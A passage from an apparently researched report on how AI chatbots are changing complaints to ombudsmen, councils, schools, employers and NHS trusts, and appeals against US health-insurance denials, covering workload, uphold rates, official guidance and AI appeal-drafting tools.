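A chatbot's answer can also prompt the complaint itself. In European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*, Belgium's Pensions Ombudsman describes people who ask an AI tool about their pension, get an answer that differs from the national pension service's, and complain because they no longer trust the official answer.

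A change in the rules can outweigh any effect of AI on the number of complaints, as happened at the Financial Ombudsman Service. Since April 2025 the service has charged professional representatives, who take a share of any award, £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year. Complaints then fell by almost a third, even though the service noticed more people using chatbots. The service reports that representatives of all kinds, including family and friends, brought 45% of cases in the spring quarter of 2025 and 10% a year later. The charge is aimed at businesses that submit cases in bulk, and people who complain for themselves still pay nothing.

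Rosenbaum calls the evidence for AI's role "circumstantial and anecdotal", though he would be surprised if AI had played no part. None of the bodies he approached seemed to have analysed the question formally. PHSO names AI, pressure on public services and better access to ombudsmen as three causes of rising demand, but says that nobody understands the causes well enough, and it is commissioning research. The breadth of the recent growth makes it likely that AI has contributed, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

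### What staff describe

The best estimate of how many claimants use AI comes from the Financial Ombudsman Service. An investigator sends both sides an initial assessment, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. In evidence to a review by the financial regulator, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated from a small sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to these assessments. It did not give the sample size or the method. The figure also covers only one stage of a case, and people who respond then may be unusually determined or dissatisfied, so the share among all complaints could be quite different.

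Other accounts are anecdotes from senior staff, without supporting counts. In Insurance News' *AI-written complaints too long and often wrong, ombudsman says*, Karen Stevens of New Zealand's Insurance & Financial Services Ombudsman Scheme mentions complaints of 300 pages, which case managers must search for the real issue. Some complaints rely on overseas information that does not apply in New Zealand, miss exclusions in the policy, or cite earlier cases that never happened.

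Reana Steyn, who heads South Africa's National Financial Ombud, told a conference in March 2026 that complaints that used to take a paragraph or two now sometimes run to 150 or even 200 pages. According to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*, her staff have to research the legal citations whether or not they are real. The financial companies also use AI to write their replies, which gives her staff more to read.

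Steyn considers it obvious that AI drafted these complaints, and given their length she is probably right. Running one through a detector would add little. Depending on the software, a result of "97% AI-generated" could mean that 97% of the passages were classed as machine-written, or that the likelihood of any machine involvement was put at 97%. Neither would show whether the claimant supplied the facts or whether they were true. The claimant might have written a full account and had a chatbot polish it, which can be enough for a detector to flag the text.

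Extremely long submissions are a poor guide to the typical complaint, since staff remember the worst ones, and they don't always come from claimants. The Financial Ombudsman Service gives the example of a response of about 200 pages to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. It came from professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of any award.

Chatbots can mislead claimants about their chances as well as about the law. A Google AI summary suggested that insurers' decisions are "frequently overturned" and that up to 90% of cases can succeed if people persist, which Stevens calls misleading. Success rates were far lower in South Africa in 2024, when the ombud decided about half of credit complaints in the consumer's favour, but only 25% of life insurance complaints, 21% of banking complaints and 12% of other insurance complaints. Stevens suspects that some people complain because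 AI has told them they will win, which would raise the number of weak complaints in particular.

False confidence may also prolong cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service says that heavy use of AI in some types of case has led people to take more entrenched positions, ask for a final decision more often, and make mistaken complaints about the service itself. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026), the health ombudsman's chief executive told MPs about similar behaviour, with 20-page challenges arriving half an hour after a decision. A caseworker has to read each one and check its references before answering.

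Staff also report benefits. The Financial Ombudsman Service's chief operating officer says in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) that AI can make a significant difference to some vulnerable people and people with neurodevelopmental conditions by helping them reach the service and explain complicated experiences. Clear submissions also let investigators get to the point sooner. The service has not said how often AI saves or wastes its staff's time, so the net effect on workload is unclear.

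### Whether ombudsmen uphold more or fewer complaints

No ombudsman's published figures separate AI-drafted complaints from the rest. Outsiders can look only at changes in the overall share of complaints upheld, which has risen in some figures and fallen in others.

| Ombudsman | Upheld in 2024–25 | Upheld in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing Ombudsman | 71% | 62% |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | 83% | 86% |
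| Scottish Public Services Ombudsman | 86% | 81% |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | 34% | 30% |

During the year, the Housing Ombudsman's staff began examining how the landlord handled the complaint in every full investigation, even if the tenant did not raise this. Without that change, Preddy reports, the rate would have fallen from 68% to 65%. Findings of "reasonable redress" rose from 13% to 20%. In such cases the landlord had failed the tenant but made an adequate offer before the ombudsman became involved, so some complaints that count as not upheld were justified.

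The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's uphold rate covers only detailed investigations. In 2024–25 the Ombudsman upheld 3,665 of 4,441, according to its *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*. The following year it decided 22,006 complaints, investigated 4,335 of them and upheld 3,707, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*. The number of complaints received rose by a third, but the number upheld rose by only about 1%.

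One possible reason is that many of the additional complaints were weak or misdirected. Another is that councils had already put things right, since the ombudsman found this in 20% more cases than the year before. Many complaints must also have been waiting for a decision, because the office received about 5,600 more than it decided. Staff screen out most complaints before a detailed investigation, so the upheld rate could stay high even if chatbots led to thousands of hopeless ones.

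The Scottish figure is based on very few cases. SPSO closed about 6,000 complaints, investigated 152 of them and upheld 123, according to *Complaints and Enquiries Determined by Sector and Outcome 2025-26*. Eight more upheld complaints would have brought the rate back to 86%. The Financial Ombudsman Service's rate varies with the kinds of dispute it closes, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Closures of motor finance cases were still affecting the rate in mid-2026.

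One report connects a falling uphold rate with AI, though it concerns complaints tenants make directly to their landlord. CustomerSure's *Your customers are now writing complaints with ChatGPT* (2026) says Beyond Housing, an English landlord, is receiving more complaints and upholding a smaller share of them. CustomerSure sells software for catching customers' problems early, and Beyond Housing is its client. The landlord's head of complaints thinks his staff now fix more failures before anyone complains, and he presents the trend as an observation, not proof of a cause. The report is only a lead for further research.

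Even a well-documented fall in the upheld rate would not show that AI harms claimants. Suppose a landlord upholds 60 of 100 complaints, and tenants then use chatbots to make 50 more, of which it upholds 20. The upheld rate drops from 60% to 53%, but 20 more tenants get redress and the outcomes of the original 100 complaints do not change.

Finding out whether AI drafting changes a claimant's chances would require a comparison like the one Shin and colleagues made with American consumer complaints. Outside researchers cannot easily do this because British ombudsmen publish their decisions but not the complaint letters. The Financial Ombudsman Service has the letters and has checked a sample for signs of AI, but it did not report how those cases ended.

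### What ombudsmen tell claimants about AI

Many ombudsmen have responded by publishing advice. Examples include the Irish Office of the Ombudsman's *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence*, the New South Wales Ombudsman's guidance, Ombudsman Western Australia's *Using AI to Write Complaints*, and the Manitoba Ombudsman's *Using AI Tools For Your Complaints*. None of these four offices bans AI, nor does Queensland's, and all five warn that it can get things wrong.

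| Office | What it accepts AI for | Main warnings | What claimants can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Organising thoughts, improving grammar | Long AI texts often lack the facts staff need, and these cases generally take longer | Specific questions on a web form, to answer in their own words |
| New South Wales | Drafting, summarising and refining | Invented policies and cases; loss of confidentiality | The same assessment process with or without AI |
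| Queensland | Shortening a draft, summarising key points | Invented law; loss of privacy; complaints to the wrong office | A form that guides them step by step |
| Western Australia | Putting a complaint into words, if they need help | Wrong facts; unclear complaints; loss of privacy | Possibly a request to rewrite; a decision by a person |
| Manitoba | Writing complaints and other messages | Laws from other places; false claims about the office's powers | A phone call; possibly a request for a simpler version |

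The New South Wales Ombudsman makes the clearest promise about how it assesses complaints, which should reassure someone who worries that staff will hold a chatbot's style against her. The promise does not cover how long the assessment takes, and the same guidance warns that wrong or unclear information can cause delay. The Manitoba Ombudsman says more bluntly that its staff may be unable to work on a complaint at all if the complainant does not supply the information they need.

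Western Australia's ombudsman also advises the agencies that people complain about. *AI in complaints* (2026) says that AI can help vulnerable people express themselves, and that its use does not matter if the agency can understand the problem. This test is sensible because it concerns what the agency needs to know and does not require guessing who wrote the text.

The rest of the advice to agencies fits that test less well. It lists signs of AI such as formal language, a rigid structure and long sentences, which also describe a letter from an anxious person trying to sound official. Only a leftover placeholder such as "[insert information]" is close to proof, and even that could come from an ordinary template. The model reply for an unclear complaint begins by telling the claimant that she may have used AI. An agency could ask for a clearer account without guessing, and a wrong guess will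 offend her.

Another template reply is for claimants who challenge an agency's answer. It says their response appears to come from AI and may have misread what the agency told them. This could save staff from arguing with a chatbot at length. But if the claimant has found a real mistake, the agency could use the reply to avoid dealing with it.

Western Australia also offers claimants a ready-made prompt for a simple, clear complaint in their own voice, with spaces for what happened and what they want. This should help with length and tone. But the prompt does not tell the chatbot to leave out laws or avoid adding facts, even though invented and irrelevant material is among the faults ombudsmen complain about most.

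Nearly all this guidance says that staff would rather have the claimant's own words, and the Financial Ombudsman Service wants to hear the claimant's "authentic voice". But for people who struggle to write, starting again without AI brings back the obstacle that the chatbot removed. Western Australia's office invites them to phone instead, and Manitoba's staff want to speak to claimants anyway. In a conversation, an investigator can ask for missing dates and find out what the person wants, whoever wrote the letter. Few people currently complain by phone or in person. Ireland's ombudsman received 16 of its 5,297 complaints in 2025 by phone and 122 in person, and the Welsh office took 236 by phone in 2025–26.

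## Complaints to councils and schools, and grievances at work

An ombudsman normally steps in only after the organisation has answered the complaint. At that first stage, a council, school or employer judges its own conduct, and the two sides often have to go on dealing with each other, as a parent and a teacher do. Staff in British councils and schools say that AI-drafted complaints are longer, more legalistic and harder to settle by talking, but almost all the evidence comes from people who receive the complaints.

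English schools first try to resolve complaints informally, according to Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*. If a parent sends a formal complaint, the school's leaders must investigate it. A parent who is still dissatisfied can go to a panel of governors or the Department for Education.

### What staff have noticed

In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported on an "AI clog" in British public bodies. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the article, *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), Lawyers in Local Government, an association of council lawyers, said that most complaints had become ten times as long as before and that the longest it knew of ran to about 200 pages. Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP, said that about half of her office's emails involve AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*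 (2026). MPs take up constituents' problems with councils and agencies, so one letter can create work in two offices.

Both figures are observations by people who do the work, not measurements. Wickens has to guess which emails involved a chatbot. Council lawyers probably see the complaints that other staff could not handle alone, which are likely to be the longest.

Surveys reach more people but still record impressions. Schools Week cites polling by Teacher Tapp in which 61% of heads had noticed AI in complaints. In a spring 2026 survey by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises schools on complaints, 45% of school leaders in England had seen more complaints that appeared to involve AI. American figures are lower. In a nationally representative survey described in *Schools Are Fielding Complaints Generated by AI. How You Can Tell* (Prothero, 2025), 6% of educators were certain they had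 received such a complaint from a parent or student, and another 10% suspected it. Among district leaders, 19% were certain, compared with 2% of teachers, so polls of managers give a poor idea of what most school staff experience.

Some councils receive far more complaints than they used to. Dorset had 2,400 in 2025–26, up from under 800 five years earlier (Bevins, *AI complaints ‘overwhelming’*). Wiltshire had 783, up 27% in a year and more than double the total four years earlier (Eichler, 2026, *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge*). Both councils link the growth to AI, but there were other causes. Wiltshire councillors heard that a spike in complaints about housing and other services explained roughly half of an earlier increase (Lepone, 2025, *Wiltshire Council sees annual complaints surge*).

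The rise is not universal either. In Scotland, East Dunbartonshire Council's *Complaints Handling Annual Report 2025/26* shows complaints rising from 497 to 749 in 2024–25, then falling to 743 the following year. Anthem Schools Trust, which runs 16 schools in England, said in Tes' *Schools face 'unsustainable' rise in AI-generated complaints* (2025) that many more of its complaints were clearly AI-drafted, and that the total had not risen but each complaint took longer to deal with.

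### Why one long letter costs so much

Suppose a council's crew has missed a resident's bin three times. She could report this in three sentences, with the dates, or use a chatbot to turn the same facts into a 20-page complaint containing ten allegations and references to five laws. This table uses invented times to show where the extra work comes from.

| Task | Three sentences | Twenty pages |
|---|---|---|
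| Read the complaint | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Check each allegation (15 minutes each) | 15 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Check each law (10 minutes each) | None | 50 minutes |
| Write the reply | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 300 minutes |

Reading accounts for only 35 of the additional 270 minutes. Half of the extra time goes on the additional allegations, because someone has to look up records or speak to the staff involved. Citing an irrelevant law also adds time, since an officer may need a lawyer to confirm that it doesn't apply. Ceredigion council in Wales says some complaints cite English laws where Welsh law differs (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*). Adam Jackson, a lawyer who advises schools, told Schools Week that parents had quoted American legislation and cases hundreds of years old.

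*Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a guide by the law firm CMS, sensibly says that organisations commonly don't have to engage with every point and should concentrate on the main issues. But staff still have to read every point to know which are weak, and an important one may be hidden among the others. For example, page 14 of a complaint about bin collection might mention that the resident is disabled and that the crew should have fetched the bin from her door.

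That detail would matter more than the five laws. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Waste and refuse* says the ombudsman may investigate a series of missed collections over several months, and may step in sooner for someone who needs assisted collections. A council that overlooked page 14 would risk a finding of fault. Three lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer point out that public bodies must also follow their published procedures and get the facts right, however a complaint was drafted. A busy officer therefore has good reason to answer more of a complaint than necessary.

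One American school superintendent told Education Week that complaints which once took 15 minutes of staff time can now take three to four hours, plus a lawyer's time. If one complaint in ten took three hours, an office with 100 complaints would need 52.5 hours to answer them instead of 25. The superintendent was probably describing the worst cases, since only one in four educators in the survey that Prothero reports said complaints they knew or suspected were AI-drafted took longer than others.

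Katie Law, the principal of a school in Wyoming, told Education Week (2025) that she had received a complaint so formal she first thought the parent had hired a lawyer. The school paid legal fees to deal with it. Law now believes AI wrote the letter, and she worries that other parents will learn to use AI this way.

### Whether the complaints have substance

Nearly all the school leaders who spoke to Schools Week said they had not upheld AI-drafted complaints. Cassandra Williams, a primary school head in Norwich, spent hours dealing with a four-page letter that accused the school of breaching human rights after a teacher covered a child's verruca with tape before gymnastics. Williams found "nothing of real substance" in it. John Walker of PHP Law, who estimates that AI wrote about a third of the complaints he handles, said he had not seen one where the threatened legal action was relevant.

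This is weak evidence that AI drafting harms a complaint's chances. The schools were judging themselves, and nobody compared the results with those of other complaints. Staff also recognise AI most easily in long, legalistic letters. If a parent uses a chatbot to write a clear half-page and the school fixes the problem, the head may never suspect AI.

A complaint can also get the law wrong and still describe a real problem. Antonia Spinks, who runs a group of schools, told Schools Week that inflamed letters often come from families struggling with the cost of living or with support for a child's special educational needs. Her schools had sometimes been unaware of these difficulties.

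Legal weaknesses matter more if the dispute goes to court. Browne Jacobson's *AI in the courtroom*, a response to a BBC report of 25 August 2026 on the burden of AI-drafted complaints, says that claims by people without lawyers often look formidable but don't show that the alleged breach caused any damage. A parent who sues because a chatbot told her she had a strong case may lose the claim and her working relationship with the school.

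### When a letter replaces a conversation

Paul Davies, a complaints manager who supports schools, says parents who draft complaints with AI tend to skip phoning or coming in to talk first. Mark Greatrex, who runs a group of schools in London and Berkshire, thinks parents choose the formal process "because it looks professional". In the Browne Jacobson survey, 63% of the leaders who had received AI-drafted complaints said parents were less willing to talk once they had used AI.

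Such a letter makes a conversation harder. It accuses a named teacher of breaking the law, so the teacher has reason to say as little as possible. It may demand a punishment the parent had not thought of until the chatbot suggested it. Once the school has opened a formal investigation, a friendly chat may look like an attempt to avoid the investigation. CMS warns that forceful letters make organisations defensive and can close off constructive discussion.

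A chatbot can also prolong a dispute after the first reply. Lawrence Foley, who runs ten schools in London and Hertfordshire, told Tes that staff sometimes spend hours on a response, then hear back within 24 hours from a parent who seems to have asked a chatbot how to take the matter further. Other parents go straight to Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, or to the agency that regulates teachers. The Department for Education and other bodies then ask his schools for assurances, which means more letters about the same incident.

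But the relationship between parent and school may have broken down before the parent used a chatbot. Parents who are too angry to talk are more likely to want a formal letter, with or without AI, so the survey's 63% does not show that chatbots made parents unwilling to talk. More than eight in ten school leaders told Tes in 2024 that vexatious complaints had increased over the previous three years, a period that began before ChatGPT's release. Claire Archibald, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, calls complaints a "symptom" of failures in communication. Chatbots most likely make existing conflicts escalate faster.

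Some parents would not have complained without a chatbot's help. Carolyn Ellis-Gage runs a special school in Norwich where many parents have very low literacy and about 53% of pupils qualify for the pupil premium, extra funding for disadvantaged children. She told Schools Week that AI had been "quite enabling" for parents who struggle to follow a complaints procedure or set out their concerns. Tes reported in February 2026 that parents who had bad experiences at school themselves may also be reluctant to complain in person, and that a chatbot makes them more confident about their writing.

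### Grievances at work

An employee has even more to fear from a complaint that goes badly, because her employer controls her pay and working hours. In Great Britain, Acas, a public body that helps to resolve workplace disputes, publishes a code of practice for grievances. Under the code, an employee who cannot settle a problem informally should put it in writing. Her employer should then hold a meeting, give her a written decision and allow an appeal. In many cases she may bring a colleague or union representative to the meeting. If she later wins a claim at an employment tribunal, the tribunal can raise her award by up to 25% if her employer unreasonably ignored the code, or cut it by up to 25% if she did.

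The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025) describes chatbot-written complaints from employees. A man quoted in the article said they were often well crafted and cited precedents convincingly enough to be hard to ignore, but that the longest ones invariably turned out to be specious. The columnist then tested a website that writes complaints for employees, telling it only that an office had more lavatories for men than for women. Within seconds it produced a persuasive letter that called this unfair and discriminatory.

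Suppose a warehouse manager keeps changing a worker's shifts at short notice, and she wants steadier hours. She asks a chatbot to write a formal grievance, and it adds claims of discrimination and breach of contract and a demand for compensation within seven days. Her manager could have fixed the rota in ten minutes, but he passes the letter to the personnel department, which consults a lawyer and tells him not to discuss it. Her case looks stronger, but she is no closer to steady hours and still reports to the same manager.

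If she had already asked her manager about her shifts three times and he had ignored her, the same formal grievance might be her best option. It would create a dated record, bring in someone else, and let her explain the problem without arguing with him face to face. But if she tells a chatbot only that she is angry about her shifts, the chatbot can't determine whether she has already tried talking to him.

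Lee's list of British cases includes some workers' disputes that reached a tribunal with suspected AI errors in them, but it doesn't count the AI-drafted grievances that employers settle before that stage.

### Limits, forms, meetings and summaries

Deborah Evans, chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government, says in Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* that many councils are considering fixed word limits on complaints. A limit would make most complaints about bins clearer, but it would be harder on a woman describing three years of failures in her father's care. It could also favour chatbot users, who can ask for a 500-word version, over people who find it difficult to summarise.

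Dorset Council decided to accept complaints only through its online form. One officer had been spending all their time entering complaints into the system, and some emails had also gone to 400 other people. The form helps the council reduce a complaint to its key points and reply only to those. Complaints manager Tony Bygrave told councillors that people who used it should get a quicker answer.

One councillor, Andy Todd, objected that the council should support its complaints team instead of closing a channel. Bygrave told the committee that people who genuinely could not use the form could still complain in other ways, including by phone. That exception helps only those who know about it, and Dorset Council's policy tells people to submit complaints through the form. The form also lets the council decide which points are key, so staff could overlook a claimant's main concern if it looks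 minor to them. Asking the claimant to confirm the council's summary before the investigation starts would reduce that risk.

Evans says councils are also considering asking residents to explain their complaints aloud. That would help people who speak more easily than they write, but it would be harder for someone who is afraid of the other side, speaks little English or cannot take a call during working hours. Some of these people turned to a chatbot to avoid such a conversation. Meetings work better when they are optional, and a worried parent or employee should be able to bring someone along.

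Councils are also trying AI themselves. Wiltshire is considering using it to summarise long emails and draft first replies, according to 凤凰网, but people would still make the decisions. In the bin example, a summary could save at most 40 of the 300 minutes unless it also reduced the number of allegations that staff check. If it did that by leaving out page 14, staff would miss the most important part of the disabled resident's complaint.

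About 40 schools use an AI tool called Companion, which logs complaints and can draft replies for a member of staff to approve. Evans is sceptical about using AI to respond, and CMS warns that it can breach confidentiality, introduce errors and make replies sound impersonal. A parent who already feels that nobody at the school listens is unlikely to be reassured by a reply drafted by AI, and may use a chatbot to answer it.

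In the Browne Jacobson survey, 58% of school leaders supported making parents try the informal stages first. Foley would stop parents from going to a regulator until they had exhausted the school's own procedure, except when the complaint concerns a head teacher or chief executive. This would spare schools from answering several bodies at once, but it would also force parents to wait for a decision from people they may have good reason to distrust, so the exception would also need to cover urgent risks to a child.

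## Patient complaints and appeals against refused treatment

Patients use chatbots to write complaints about poor care and appeals against health insurers' refusals to pay. A complaint works best as a short, plain account of what happened, while an appeal is often long and technical because it has to show that the patient meets the insurer's conditions. Chatbots tend to produce formal, structured text full of references, which can help an appeal but weakens a complaint.

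### What a complaint about care is for

Suppose an elderly man rings for help in an English hospital at night, waits forty minutes and falls on his way to the toilet. His daughter complains to the NHS trust that runs the hospital. She wants an apology, and she wants to know why nobody came and what the ward will change. If the trust's answer doesn't satisfy her, she can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which renamed itself the Public Service Ombudsman in 2026. The ombudsman can recommend an explanation, an apology, a new procedure or a payment, but suggests that people who want a very large sum may be better off taking legal action.

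A woman complaining to the ombudsman about her father's fall does not need a legal argument, as with other ombudsmen. The trust has the medical notes and the staff rota, but it does not have her account of what she saw, whom she spoke to and how the fall affected him.

Trusts also use complaints to find out what is going wrong. *Learning from complaints* (2026), an ombudsman briefing based on conversations with NHS leaders, describes boards that read samples of complaints and trusts that use AI to look for patterns in them. If a chatbot adds an alleged breach of infection control to a complaint about a fall, it wastes an investigator's time and may distort those patterns.

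### Rising numbers and longer letters

The NHS in England received 256,777 written complaints in 2024–25, a record and 6.1% more than the year before, according to The Independent's *Written complaints to NHS in England surge to record high*. Every trust that contributed to the ombudsman's briefing reported a rise, in some cases of up to 100%. They also reported more AI-drafted complaints, but nobody has counted these nationally. The trusts described other pressures, including strained relations between patients and clinicians and scandals elsewhere that prompt complaints locally. One practice manager told Pulse, a magazine for GPs (family doctors), that expectations had risen after the politician Wes Streeting said contacting a GP should be like ordering a pizza.

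Complaints about doctors to their regulator, the General Medical Council, rose by 25% between 2024 and 2025, and the council closed 90% of them at the first sift. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2026) points out that the figures do not explain the rise. The high closure rate would fit an increase in weak AI-drafted complaints only if the council used to close a smaller share.

The ombudsman is also under strain. In *Making a complaint*, it reports that complaints needing further investigation rose 31% over the past year and that waits can last up to eight months.

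Health staff describe AI-drafted letters much as council and school staff do. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes letters of dozens of pages with wrong legal arguments and invented information. In Pulse's *Patients using AI to send legal letters to GP practices*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing complaints and claims, says a very simple complaint can now take up five or six pages. Staff read it all, then phone the patient to ask what the complaint is about, which she says roughly doubles the work. She has also seen 25-page letters from people bringing legal claims without a solicitor. In *Medics seeing surge in AI-generated complaints, says indemnity body*, her organisation reports a similar surge among its members in Malaysia.

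These are the impressions of people who answer or defend complaints, though the trusts in the ombudsman's briefing also said AI can help patients explain themselves more clearly. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how health staff read such letters. A useful one would give complaints handlers a patient's own account and a chatbot's version of the same events, then record how long they took, which problems they identified and whether they needed to phone the patient.

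### What the ombudsman advises

In *Using AI to help write your complaint* (2026), the ombudsman accepts that some people will use a chatbot, and tells them not to ask it for legal arguments, formal legal language or references to laws. It offers five prompts to copy, including one for putting events in order and one for describing the effects on the patient's daily life and connecting each to what went wrong. The last is an instruction to be concise, use only the information provided and invent nothing. Western Australia's ombudsman left this instruction out of its ready-made prompt.

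These prompts deal well with length, tone and made-up details, but they don't ask the chatbot to point out missing information. If the daughter forgets to give the date of the fall, she may get a clear, polite letter that leaves it out, and the trust will still have to phone her for it.

GPs give similar advice. A committee representing GPs in Gloucestershire asks patients to complain in their "own words", and committees elsewhere have adapted its guidance, as Pye (2026) reports in *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI*. Londonwide LMCs, which represents GPs in London, suggests that patients explain what happened, when, how it affected them and what they would like the practice to do.

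### Sending a complaint back

Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust warns patients that AI-written text can make a complaint too complicated or add irrelevant legal references. The trust says it may then take longer to review the complaint, "or we may need to ask you to resubmit it". It took the wording from the ombudsman, which still uses it on the page about its complaint form but left it out of the newer guidance.

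A case from private healthcare shows why staff might want a fresh start. In ISCAS's *Case Study*, a patient's AI-drafted letters raised so many additional points that the patient and the provider never agreed on what to investigate. The complaint stalled, and nobody looked into the patient's original concerns.

But asking someone to resubmit a complaint can lead them to drop it. They may be ill or grieving, and may have used a chatbot because they find writing hard. Healthwatch's *Urgent reform needed as NHS complaint numbers reach a new high* (2025) describes people who feared that speaking up would affect their care, and services that responded to complaints slowly and defensively. Someone who expects that treatment will see a returned letter as a refusal to listen. Resubmitting also takes time, and the ombudsman normally expects people to contact it within a year of learning about the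 problem.

The request is fairer if staff say which parts they can't follow, start work on the parts they can, and offer to take the rest by phone. It becomes a barrier if they return a letter because it sounds like a chatbot, or don't tell the patient what would be acceptable. Mid Cheshire doesn't specify in its notice which approach patients should expect. The ombudsman does offer alternatives to rewriting. People can phone, ask for the form in another format, or get help from a friend or an advocate.

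Trusts also use AI. At Newham hospital in London, Barts Health used Microsoft Copilot to cut the time staff spent drafting replies to complaints by more than half over six months. The trust also reopened significantly fewer cases. The law firm CMS argues that AI has created an "uneven playing field" in favour of complainants, because they can write quickly while organisations must still investigate properly. Organisations do still have to investigate, but Newham's experience suggests that they can save time on writing replies. A trust that drafts its replies with AI can reasonably object to an unclear complaint, but has little reason to object that the patient used AI.

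Invented details are a greater danger to the patient than an official's irritation. Consulting Room, an industry website, advises private clinics to look for signs of AI in complaints and calls mismatches with the clinical notes "a powerful point in the provider's defence". If a chatbot guesses that the father waited two hours and the call-bell log shows forty minutes, the trust has a reason to doubt the rest of his daughter's account, even though a forty-minute wait was bad enough to justify a complaint.

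### How Americans appeal a refusal to pay

An American health insurer can deny coverage before a treatment, when a doctor asks for approval (prior authorisation), or afterwards, by refusing to pay the bill. The patient can then ask the insurer to reconsider, which is called an internal appeal. She typically has 180 days to do so, according to *Your insurer’s AI denied your claim in 1.2 seconds* (Komando, 2026). If the insurer upholds the denial, she may have the right to an external review by someone independent of the company, but only for certain types of denial.

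The fullest public figures are for plans that people buy themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, and cover bills from doctors and hospitals that contract with the insurer. The health policy organisation KFF analysed these figures in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

| Stage | 2024 figure |
|---|---|
| Claims received | 451 million |
| Claims denied | About 85 million (19%) |
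| Internal appeals | At least 262,982 (0.3% of denials) |
| Internal appeals that succeeded | About 34% |
| External appeals | At least 5,881 (4% of failed internal appeals) |

In 2023 about 44% of internal appeals had succeeded, according to an earlier analysis by KFF.

Patients did not appeal 99.7% of denials, but some of those claims were invalid or could be fixed without an appeal. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as duplicate claims or missing information, for 25% of denials. A doctor's office can often fix these by sending a new claim, though the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one. Another 13% were for services the plan excludes. A persuasive letter could help most in disputes over medical necessity, which insurers cited in only 5% of denials, although 36% fell under "other".

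Surveys of patients give very different results. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a Commonwealth Fund survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, in which 21% said they or a relative had been refused coverage in the past year. About half of those had appealed. People remember the refusals that made them lose treatment or money, and probably never hear about many of the duplicate bills in the insurers' statistics.

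Many patients don't know their appeal rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. A chatbot could help a lot just by telling patients that external review exists.

### Why these appeals suit a chatbot

Insurers publish conditions for covering many treatments, and an appeal succeeds by showing from the medical record that the patient meets them. If an insurer refuses to cover an expensive arthritis drug, a good letter would go through the insurer's conditions for that drug one by one, as in this invented example.

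| Insurer's condition | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| A specialist has diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis | Rheumatologist's letter of 4 February |
| The patient has tried methotrexate for three months | Prescribed from March to July, with no improvement |
| The patient has tried a second drug for three months | Stopped after five weeks because tests showed liver damage |

The patient doesn't strictly meet the last condition. A chatbot that compares the two documents can spot this and suggest that she ask her doctor for a letter explaining why another seven weeks would have been dangerous. If it just writes that she has "exhausted all alternatives", the insurer's reviewer will notice the unmet condition.

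Appeals against refused treatment suit language models, which are good at searching long documents, matching passages and setting out the result in order. Legal and medical references belong in the letter, provided they are real. Length does less harm in these appeals than in a hospital complaint, because the reviewer can check each section against the same list of conditions. *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* (Potter, 2026) describes an 11-page medical and legal appeal by Donald Grant, whose insurer had refused to cover surgery. Grant sent it to the parent company's chief executive and won approval, though his choice of recipient may have helped as much as the letter itself. Disability benefit appeals also depend on matching evidence to fixed criteria.

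The software company IntuitionLabs describes a test on invented cases in which AI-drafted appeals were clinically strong but had gaps in the billing codes, the length of treatment requested and the plans for follow-up. Invented cases are thin evidence, but the finding is plausible. Such gaps are worth checking for because they are easy to miss in a fluent letter, and a missing code can lead to another denial on administrative grounds. Even a complete letter cannot win coverage for a treatment that the plan validly excludes.

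### Tools that write appeals

Holden Karau, a software engineer in California, launched Fight Health Insurance in August 2024. As Healthcare Economist's *AI Health Insurance Technology* (2024) explains, the user scans the denial letter, removes her name and address, and turns the image into text. She can add her own account and documents from the insurer before the software drafts an appeal. The service is free, with an optional $5 charge for faxing the letter.

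Counterforce Health, based in North Carolina, is also free. Users upload the denial letter, the insurance policy and supporting documents such as a doctor's letter, and the software searches the policy for the best argument, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). It also draws on earlier successful appeals and sends copies of the appeal to state insurance regulators, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports. Its founder, Neal Shah, told CityView that the software's hallucination rate was 0%. That figure is unreliable, but the letters cite sources for their facts, so patients can check them.

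Claimable charges about $40 to $50 per appeal and, according to PYMNTS, covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments. Keeping the list narrow lets the company prepare the clinical evidence and arguments for each treatment in advance. It can also choose treatments where appeals have a good chance of succeeding.

### What the success rates are worth

The only success rates for these tools come from the people who make them, and they vary.

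| Tool | Success its makers report | Their figure for appeals in general |
|---|---|---|
| Claimable | 75% to over 85% | About 50% (implied) |
| Counterforce Health | Over 50% or over 70% | 40%, or 40–50% |
| Fight Health Insurance | Unclear | None |

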